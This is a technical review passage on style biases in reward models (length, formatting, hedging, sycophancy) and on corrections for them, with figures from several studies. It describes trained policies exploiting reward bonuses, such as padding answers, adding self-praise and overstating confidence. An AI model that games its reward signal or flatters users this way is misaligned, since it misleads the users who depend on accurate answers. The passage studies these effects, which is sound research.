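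The same formula applies to quality. If quality had a correlation of 0.5 with the score, the highest-scoring of 64 drafts would be 1.17 standard deviations better than average, so the style shift would be a fairly small side effect. Drawing more drafts increases both shifts slowly. The formula also assumes that the score changes steadily with length, which may not hold for a reward model that penalises only very long answers.

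Zhang and colleagues measured how a formatting bias affects selection, using one of their deliberately biased reward models. Its training data included added pairs that favoured bold text (0.7 per cent of the data) and lists (1.4 per cent). The model chose the bold version of otherwise identical responses 83 per cent of the time and the list version 80 per cent. When it picked the best of 256 drafts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

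On a bell-curve scale, the rise in bold text is about 0.23 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 under the formula. The correlation among drafts for one prompt was probably higher, because selection can't add bold text when none of the prompt's drafts use it. Even so, a near-total preference on matched pairs had a modest effect on ordinary drafts, which also differ in many other ways.

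Best-of-N also improves results when a reward model scores content accurately. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested their V2 models on five sets of questions with checkable answers. They report that results kept improving as N grew for every model on every set, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one set.

### Training moves the policy itself

Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the chosen draft is always something the policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

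average R − η · KL(policy, starting policy)

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/η) and rescales. In the bell-curve model, this moves the average style by r·σ/η standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores. Best-of-N is limited by e_N, which barely grows as N increases, but a developer can make σ/η as large as they like by weakening the penalty.

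Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate the best of 64 drafts and does this ten times, each time sampling from the newly trained policy. If the spread of the drafts and the correlation of 0.10 stayed the same, style would move by 2.3 standard deviations. A single selection would need more than 10^100 drafts to move it that far. In practice, the spread would probably narrow, which would slow the drift.

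Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested how fast a policy exploits a known bonus. They trained policies based on Llama 3.1 8B with scores from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Their main algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples eight responses per prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One policy answered directly, and the other first wrote out its reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

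For this test, they added half a standard deviation, or 6.81 points, to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely".

| Training step | Direct answers with "absolutely" | Answers after reasoning with "absolutely" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Under the bell-curve model, picking the best of 64 drafts with the same bonus would raise the word's frequency from 3 per cent to only about 8 per cent, whereas training raised it to 95 per cent in 100 steps. The change started slowly for direct answers because, at 3 per cent, only about one in five groups of eight contains the word, so for most prompts there is nothing to reinforce. As the word spreads, more groups contain it and the change speeds up.

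The biases that audits have found are more complex than a fixed bonus for one word. A preference for length may weaken or reverse as answers get longer, which would stop answers from becoming extremely long.

### Formatting bias in trained policies

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with their four reward models, three of which they had deliberately biased. They first tried offline DPO, in which the policy writes five responses to each prompt before training starts, the reward model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. The starting policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, already used a lot of formatting, and training with any of the four reward models made it use more bold text and lists. This included the reward model with no added bias, whose training data contained no responses with the tested formatting. Removing formatted responses from the preference data was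 therefore not enough to prevent the drift.

The next experiment compared offline DPO with two methods that collect new responses during training. Iterative DPO repeats the sampling and labelling in three rounds of 20,000 prompts. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy on its own fresh responses. All three methods used the reward model with both biases and the same number of scored responses, and all started from a version of Llama 3 8B that used much less formatting.

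| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |

On the bell-curve scale, iterative DPO shifted the use of bold text by about 2.1 standard deviations, roughly nine times as far as selecting the best of 256 drafts did with the same reward model. The two experiments started from different policies, so the ratio is only a rough guide. After its first round, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after training on three times as many prompts. This suggests that most of the later growth came from sampling again from the changed policy rather than from the amount of data.

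Iterative DPO also tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval. That score controls for length but not for bold text, which GPT-4 strongly prefers, so some of the gain may come from formatting. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, iterative DPO gained 3.6 points and PPO lost 3.3.

A policy can end up with heavy formatting even without deliberate bias. Zhang and colleagues also measured a public policy from RLHFlow, an earlier project that involved some of the same researchers. RLHFlow had trained it with iterative DPO, using a reward model with no such pairs added. The policy used bold text in 41.5 per cent of its responses, more than any policy in the table.

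### Does RM-Bench predict the trained policy?

If Hard accuracy measures resistance to style, reward models that score well on it should produce policies that rely less on style. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, tested this with four reward models from the Allen Institute's Tulu 2.5 series. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset and had a matching policy trained with PPO under the same settings. None of the reward models came from Skywork or InternLM.

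Each policy was scored on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts judged by a language model, with and without a correction for length and markdown. A policy that loses less from the correction owes less of its score to style. A reward model's higher Hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat domain went with a smaller loss. This is the expected direction, but with four models even a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24.

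The RM-Bench paper compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with the results of policies trained with them on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The abstract calls the RM-Bench correlation strong, but the results section more accurately calls it moderate.

The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four models in three domains. Those points are not independent, because a generally good reward model can do well in all three domains. With only four independent observations, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45, and the correlation would have to be 0.95 for the p-value to reach 0.05. Even with 12 independent points, the difference between the correlations of 0.55 and 0.21 is less than one standard error.

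The comparison uses Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code responses tend to share a style. That is reasonable, but with so few models, a different choice of measure could also change the result noticeably. The test gives some support to using RM-Bench to choose a reward model, but very little evidence about how much a given gain in Hard accuracy would change a policy.

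### Policies trained on Skywork rewards

Few papers report the length or formatting of responses from policies trained on Skywork's scores. The most direct figures come from Bhaskar and colleagues, who compared their Llama 3.1 8B policies before and after GRPO, this time without the bonus for "absolutely". The table shows the average change per response on prompts from AlpacaEval and WildBench, a set of real user requests.

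| Feature | Direct answers | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Closing offers that invite another question | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Self-praise, such as calling the answer comprehensive | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The changes in length and bullet points match the preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in reward models, including this one. People in that study also preferred lists, but they didn't share the models' preference for length. They chose between a list and prose, so their choices don't show whether they would want nearly seven more bullet points in an average response.

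Some of the extra length may be useful. The direct policy's WildBench score rose from −10.6 to 33.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.8 to 46.7. The researchers didn't count these features in policies trained on other reward models, so the table doesn't show how much of the change is specific to Skywork.

A small human comparison raises doubts about the automatic scores. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose answers were very short, to the direct policy 60 per cent of the time. On the full WildBench test, the automatic judge scored the direct policy much higher, at 33.2 against 16.3. With only 50 prompts, the human result could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the judge gave too much credit to length or formatting.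 The policy that reasoned first beat the 70B model in both comparisons.

Training also made the policies worse at following explicit rules about form, such as a request to avoid commas. On IFEval, which tests such rules, the direct policy's score fell from 50.5 to 36.8 and the reasoning policy's from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, since a model trained on general preferences has trouble checking whether a response obeys a specific rule.

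Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained policies based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with four of their reward models. They reported scores averaged over four chat benchmarks but gave no figures for length or formatting.

| Reward model used in training | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
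| V2, Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The V2 models produced better policies than their predecessors. V2 is both better at judging content and less sensitive to style, so the gain can't be attributed to either improvement alone. The paper's human evaluation doesn't resolve this because people did not judge the trained policies.

Other developers add their own penalties for long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Skywork's V2 model based on Llama-3.2-1B as a general reward while training policies to write factual long-form answers. To discourage redundant text, it adds a separate penalty that starts at a set length and grows steadily to −1 at the maximum length. The penalty shows that the developers expected padding, but not that the Skywork model was the cause, because the policy had other rewards too.

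There is even less evidence about InternLM's reward models. *PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of reinforcement learning, includes internlm2-7b-reward and the Llama-based V2 model in a varied set of ten reward models, but their inclusion shows only that they are used in research, not what style a policy trained on either one would have.

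## Corrections and the biases they leave or create

Policies trained on Skywork's scores wrote longer answers with more bullet points. To avoid this, a developer can correct the reward model instead of building a new one. The simplest corrections adjust the score after the model has produced it. Others train the model further, or change its weights or activations (the numbers it computes internally for a text). Most published corrections shrink the bias they target, but some reverse it. A correction that looks successful on a benchmark can still push a trained policy towards a different fault.

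### Subtracting length from the score

The crudest correction takes a fixed amount off the score r for each character of a response of length L:

corrected score = r − α·L

Shinoda and colleagues tested this with α = 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by one point. The effect depends on the reward model. One point is small compared with the average reward gap Nadaf measured between paired responses for Skywork's 8B v0.2 model, but many times the gap for ArmoRM.

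The 2024 method by Huang and colleagues subtracts the usual score for a response's length from its score. It estimates the usual score by fitting a line to the scores of responses of similar length, weighting the nearest lengths most. Shinoda and colleagues ran both methods on RM-Bench with FsfairX and GRM-gemma2-2B, which was trained on Skywork's 2024 data.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
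|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Huang and colleagues | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Huang and colleagues | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

The regression method almost exactly cancelled GRM's style preference but reversed FsfairX's, which went from 0.60 to −0.30 standard deviations on the bell-curve scale used earlier for RM-Bench. Normal accuracy fell slightly for both models, so neither became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

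The method can also fail within a single prompt, as the AlpacaEval results showed, because it estimates the link between length and score across many prompts. On GSM8K, the four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* had almost no within-prompt correlation between length and score. After the correction, the correlation ranged from 0.074 to 0.146, so the method had created a preference for length. A likely cause is that harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, so length correlates negatively with score across prompts and the method compensates by adding points for it. The correction also lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent when it picked the best of 64 solutions.

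A length correction can also shorten the answers of a policy trained with the corrected scores. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM's scores to label responses and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the labels with DPO. With the fixed penalty, the trained policy's answers on AlpacaEval were 28 per cent shorter than without it. The penalty raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5 to 44.5 but lowered its ordinary win rate from 47.5 to 40.2. With the same penalty, a policy based on Gemma 2 9B wrote answers 7 per cent shorter than Gemma's before this training.

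### Retraining on pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models they had audited by training them further on new preference pairs. For each feature, they took four steps:

1. Label the chosen and rejected responses in Skywork's 2024 data for the feature, such as jargon.
2. Keep the pairs in which neither response has it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, and leave the chosen response as it was.
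4. Fine-tune the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For lists and jargon, the team added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

The response with the feature is always labelled as the worse one, so the reward model learns to reward the feature less. Miscalibration, averaged over the five features and four reward models, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

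| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The whole improvement comes from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Neither rise is statistically clear, nor is the fall for length. The intervals are probably too wide, because the formula treats the results before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same 100 pairs.

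One would still expect these rises from the method. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose the sycophantic reply no more often. Every new pair lowers the skew, whatever its starting point, so a feature that began at the human level ends up below it. A developer could avoid this by measuring human preferences first and correcting only the features that a model favours more than people do.

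In the new training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response, so a reward model could lower its loss partly by penalising traces of that rewriting instead of the feature. The audit avoided this weakness because GPT-4o rewrote both versions of each answer, and the traces mostly cancelled.

### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* tests a correction that needs no further training. A reward model turns the whole text into a vector h, and its final layer, the reward head, computes the score as w·h plus a constant, where w is a vector of weights. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this vector space that corresponds to the bias, and remove it.

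To find the length direction, they take the average vector for verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. For each new response, they then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α·(p·h)·p

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. To correct for several biases, the researchers use several directions, first making them perpendicular to one another so that they do not subtract the same component twice.

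To illustrate the effect in two dimensions, let the head's weights be w = (1, −2) and the length direction be p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the model subtracts one point for each unit of verbosity. The verbose answer below is the concise one moved two units along p.

| Response | h | p·h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
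| Correct, verbose | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Wrong | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

Before the correction, the wrong answer scores higher than the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers score 3.2, above the wrong one. The margin between the concise correct answer and the wrong one also grows from 1 to 1.6, which helps here, because those two differ along p. But if a right and a wrong answer differed only along p, the correction would leave them tied, because it removes any information about quality in the length direction along with the bias.

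The same algebra shows that, for a linear head, removing p from the activations is equivalent to editing the weights:

w′ = w − α·(w·p)·p

A developer can therefore make the change once and use the reward model as before.

### Results for length and hedging

Fein and colleagues repeated the school-mathematics test after removing the length direction. A fully corrected model would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution was concise or verbose.

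| Reward model | Concise correct wins: before / after | Verbose correct wins: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 |

The correction works against both a penalty for length and a preference for it, though the change for the Llama-based V2 model isn't statistically significant. Without its preference for length, DeBERTa chose correctly slightly less than half the time on both kinds of solution, so it had almost no ability to judge them even before the correction.

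The hedging direction came from comparing answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" with the same answers stated plainly. Adding this hedge to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy, and removing the direction cut the average loss from 27.1 points to 0.8 for the Llama-based V2 model and from 23.1 to 1.8 for the Qwen3-8B version. These tests use the sentence that defined the direction, so they are the easiest case. For a broader check, the team collected 257 pairs from RewardBench 2 on which the correction had changed a reward model's choice, and asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a real but modest effect on ordinary text.

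As a side effect, the correction weakens the reward model's preference for direct answers even when it can identify the right one. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions that the Llama-based V2 model ranked correctly, it preferred the direct right answer to the hedged one every time before the correction and 59.9 per cent of the time afterwards. Training a policy on these scores would do little to discourage it from hedging arithmetic it gets right. The correction works much better on the factual questions of PlausibleQA. There, the preference for directness fell from 98.8 to 74.3 per cent where the model could identify the answer and from 87.2 to 23.1 per cent where it could not, so the score for a hedge came to depend on whether the model could identify the answer.

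The right strength also varies by model. In the test of how well "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels correlate with correctness, full-strength removal raised the correlation for the Qwen3-8B model from 0.182 to 0.386 but cut it for the Llama-based model from 0.350 to 0.129. At half strength, the Llama-based model kept its original correlation. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to about zero for both models. Correcting a new reward model at a default strength could easily destroy a useful signal.

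### Effects on accuracy and on selection

Removing the length direction lowered the five models' mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and so did removing the directions for length, position, hedging and confidence labels together. Fein and colleagues call this "non-inferior" because the loss is smaller than five percentage points. That margin is generous, since they chose it to match the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard. The combined correction lowered Skywork's Llama-based model from 89.4 to 88.9 and left its Qwen3-8B model at 85.4. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points.

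Accuracy does not reflect changes in the scale of the scores. For the Qwen3-8B model, removing the length, position and hedging directions cut the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.68 to 5.52. A change in scale does not affect best-of-N, which depends only on the ranking. In reinforcement learning, however, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A developer who swaps the corrected model into an existing setup may therefore see a less biased policy simply because the policy has learned less overall.

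The team also tested selecting among 64 drafts for each AlpacaEval prompt. They built a new length direction from the longest and shortest drafts, because the one from mathematics did not suit open-ended questions. The average absolute within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Under the earlier best-of-N formula, that reduces the length shift in the chosen draft from about 0.23 to 0.09 standard deviations.

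Correction had little effect on quality. Drafts chosen by the corrected V2 models beat drafts chosen by the originals in 51.5 to 51.8 per cent of length-controlled comparisons, while the Allen Institute's model did worse after correction, at 46.2 per cent. On GSM8K, mean accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but DeBERTa's gain of 3.6 points accounts for all of the increase. The three Skywork models, which had almost no length bias among ordinary drafts to remove, changed by 0.2 points or less.

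### Why agreement with the user resisted

Fein and colleagues tried the same method on sycophancy, building a direction from answers that agree with the user's suggestion and answers that disagree. On BigBench, removing this direction from the Qwen3-8B model reduced how often a wrong suggestion led the model away from a right answer, from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. It also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to a right answer it would otherwise have missed, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the Allen Institute's model on school mathematics, wrong suggestions swayed the model more often after the removal (88.7 per cent, up from 75.6), and correct ones helped it far less often (27.6 per cent, down from 96.3).

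A bias toward agreeing with the user is hard to correct because agreement isn't wrong in itself. If a reward model adds a bonus to any answer that matches the user's suggestion, removing the bonus lowers the scores of those answers whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the correct answer, and no single direction for "agrees with the user" contains that information.

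A second analysis supports this explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate two groups using the activations, and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance). When separating verbose from concise solutions, the classifier had an AUC between 0.999 and 1.000 for the three V2 models, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 after one direction was removed. When separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.77 before any removal, so there was hardly a direction to remove.

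A reward model that ignores users' guesses loses the help of the correct ones, but this may be acceptable in some uses. For example, a developer training a policy to correct its users would rather have such a reward model than one that follows their guesses.

### Fixing the neurons that track style

Shinoda and colleagues proposed a method called CIRM that corrects several features at once while the reward model is scoring. It covers length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text, and works in three steps:

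1. Run 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and record each neuron's activation after the last word.
2. For each feature, find the neurons whose activations have the most positive and most negative rank correlations with it. A search over RewardBench examples decides how many neurons to take.
3. When scoring a new response, replace the activations of those neurons with their median values.

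Both responses in a pair then have the same values in those neurons, so the neurons can't contribute to the difference in score. The search selected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM-gemma2-2B and 0.085 per cent in FsfairX.

CIRM had only a slight effect on style bias. RM-Bench Hard accuracy rose from 45.7 to 47.6 for GRM and fell from 49.8 to 49.0 for FsfairX, while Easy accuracy changed by half a point. CIRM avoided the reversal seen with the length corrections mainly because it changed so little. The small effect may come from the search, which tunes the number of neurons on RewardBench, where style hardly matters. The study has no figures for Skywork's or InternLM's own models.

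Policies trained on the corrected labels improved in some settings. With GRM as the labeller, Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5 to 41.9, and its ordinary win rate rose from 47.5 to 50.1. With Gemma as the policy, the length-controlled rate rose by 0.4 points and the ordinary rate fell by 0.6.

### BiasReducer and edits chosen for each dataset

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method that edits the reward head, as the direction-removal method effectively does, but chooses the edit to suit the data. It considers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

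1. **Learn to detect each feature.** A small network learns to compress and rebuild the difference between the activations of the chosen and rejected responses, using 53,678 pairs from Skywork's 2024 data. Extra training terms tie one of its internal numbers to each feature. For length, that number has to track differences in word count and move the right way when a response is rewritten to be longer or shorter.
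2. **Prepare an edit for each feature.** The direction C is the one along which activations vary together with the feature's number. The edit is w′ = w − λ·(w·C)/(C·C)·C, which is the formula for removing a direction, with strength λ. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount.
3. **Select edits for a new dataset.** Using the responses but not the labels, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. One variant applies the top edit. The other, BiasReducer-M, combines up to four.

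The researchers tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and InternLM's 7B model, on three sets of response pairs. The first is RM-Bench Hard. The second consists of seven subsets of JudgeBiasBench, another 2026 benchmark, that cover superficial qualities: length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The researchers built the third, Arena-StyleConflict, from votes by Chatbot Arena users. In each of its 1,000 pairs, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much markdown, but the user chose the shorter one.

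For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on extra pairs made by the procedure from *RRM*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Version | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 60.0 | 73.9 | 22.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuned | 65.3 | 77.3 | 30.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-1.7B | BiasReducer-M | 66.9 | 75.6 | 39.7 |
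| InternLM 7B | Original | 58.3 | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| InternLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 60.8 | 62.3 | 48.9 |
| InternLM 7B | BiasReducer-M | 63.9 | 63.7 | 69.6 |

The gains are larger than CIRM's and require no retraining, although fine-tuning did better for the Skywork model on JudgeBiasBench. InternLM's model gained on RM-Bench Hard in the domains where it had a style bias. Its chat accuracy rose from 19.1 to 39.9, while its maths accuracy, which style had hardly affected before, fell from 66.8 to 65.9.

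The RM-Bench totals in this table are not comparable with the benchmark's own totals, because the table weights each domain by its number of prompts and the benchmark weights domains equally. With equal weights, InternLM's model goes from 46.9 to 56.5 and Skywork's from 54.9 to 62.9. Equal weighting would also raise the 2024 Hard score of InternLM's 20B model from 50.7 to about 60, which probably explains most of the gap between 50.7 and the 62.8 that Skywork later published.

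All three tests can reward overcorrection, Arena-StyleConflict most of all. The longer response lost in every one of its pairs, so a program that always picks the shorter response would score 100 per cent, and any edit that penalises length raises the score, even if it goes too far. A sound reward model could also do poorly, because the set leaves out every pair in which users rightly preferred the longer answer. Liu and colleagues likewise report RM-Bench's Hard accuracy without Easy or Normal, so the reversal that the length corrections caused in FsfairX would look like a success in their tables. The second stage's limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but it relies on held-out pairs that mostly carry ArmoRM's labels.

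Choosing edits by dataset helps on average, but not on every benchmark. On Arena-StyleConflict, a single edit chosen for the data gained an average of 15.7 points across the five models, compared with 10.1 for the best fixed edit. On RM-Bench Hard, the fixed edit did slightly better, gaining 6.6 points compared with 6.2. Because the edit is chosen once per dataset, or once per subset in JudgeBiasBench, it can't be adjusted for each question. Bu and colleagues' results on length suggest that a correction should keep the credit for length on questions that need detail and remove it on questions that don't.

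### Reward bias substitution

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues argued that correcting for one feature can redirect a policy's training towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote *One Bias After Another*, and the paper lists that study's direction removal among the methods at risk.

The argument's first observation is that features such as length, confidence and sycophancy correlate with one another and partly indicate quality. The second is that developers test a correction on a fixed set of responses, which the paper calls the audit distribution, whereas training rewards whatever the policy comes to write.

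In the formal model, the reward is a weighted sum of features plus a remainder. The standard correction estimates a feature's weight on the audit responses and subtracts that feature's contribution. Re-estimating the weights on the same responses gives exactly zero for that feature and leaves every other weight unchanged, so the correction always passes the audit.

The bell-curve model used earlier for training shows why a policy may still drift. Suppose length and confidence are standardised, have correlation ρ among the starting policy's responses, and carry reward weights g_L and g_C. Training with penalty strength η then shifts their averages by

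length: (g_L + ρ·g_C)/η

confidence: (g_C + ρ·g_L)/η

Let g_L = 0.5, g_C = 0.3, η = 1 and ρ = −0.4, so that longer answers tend to sound less certain. Training makes the policy longer by 0.38 standard deviations and more confident by 0.10. Setting g_L to zero changes the length shift to −0.12 and triples the confidence shift to 0.30, although the reward for confidence is the same, because the reward for length had been holding confidence down. With ρ = +0.4, the same correction would lower the confidence shift from 0.50 to 0.30, so removing one bias would reduce the other. Whether substitution occurs therefore depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the policy's own writing.

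The paper's framework doesn't require a normal distribution, but it covers only single responses, not conversations, and assumes that the policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective. It also assumes that no feature is a combination of the others. It treats a feature as irrelevant if, among the audit responses, true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are known. Real features rarely divide so neatly into relevant and irrelevant. Length, for example, matters for some questions and not for others, and the framework would then class it as relevant overall.

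Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by whether true quality rises and whether another irrelevant feature changes. They prove that no score calculated on the audit responses alone can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response, because a policy can end up writing responses unlike any in the audit. Testing on the responses that optimisation produces, while tracking features other than the target, can distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

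### The length-penalty experiment

To show the effect, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with scores from the Llama-based V2 model, minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ·(tokens/100)

The experiment used four random seeds for each penalty weight (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions didn't change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

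This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that length measurements would not reveal. It is weaker evidence about corrections that remove a bias accurately. The V2 model only slightly preferred longer responses to the same open-ended question, so a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens may have greatly overcorrected and created a new bias. Brevity could also explain some of the rise in confidence, through the negative correlation in the example above. Qualifications add length, so a policy penalized for length may drop them even if the reward model doesn't score confident wording higher.

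### What corrections of several features add

If the trouble comes from correcting features one at a time, correcting several together should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on 1,500 pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent for length, from 47.5 to about 23 for jargon and from about 61 to 38.5 for vagueness. All three moved towards the human rates, and miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, so correcting one did not undo another. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 per cent. But they left out lists and sycophancy, the two features that had got worse under separate correction, and did not train a policy. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, the comparison can't rule out substitution.

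Shinoda and colleagues did look at trained policies. After DPO with GRM's uncorrected labels, Gemma used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. It used 0.66 with the fixed length penalty, 0.62 with the correction by Huang and colleagues, and 0.49 with CIRM. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the increases under the first two corrections, which adjust for length alone, because there were only 80 questions and well under one mark per answer. The increases could also be substitution, but other results don't fit that explanation well. Neither length correction raised the count when FsfairX was the labeller. The fixed penalty also made GRM's labels less favourable to exclamation marks, with the response containing more of them winning 59.0 per cent of comparisons, down from 67.6, yet the policy used more.

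Liu and colleagues provide the most direct counter-evidence. They used GRPO to train one policy with a Mistral-based reward model and another with the same model after applying BiasReducer-M. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy | Reward | Mean words | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward model | 331 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
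| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward model | 318 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Length and sycophancy fell together, and quality held steady or rose, so a correction for several features can reduce length without increasing sycophancy. But the table does not include expressed confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that changed in the length-penalty experiment. The Mistral-based model also gained 35.8 points on Arena-StyleConflict, more than any other model in the study, and the policy training used neither Skywork's nor InternLM's model. To test the two claims against each other, researchers could repeat the length-penalty experiment, replacing the penalty with a BiasReducer edit to the Llama-based V2 model, and measure length, confidence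 and TriviaQA accuracy.
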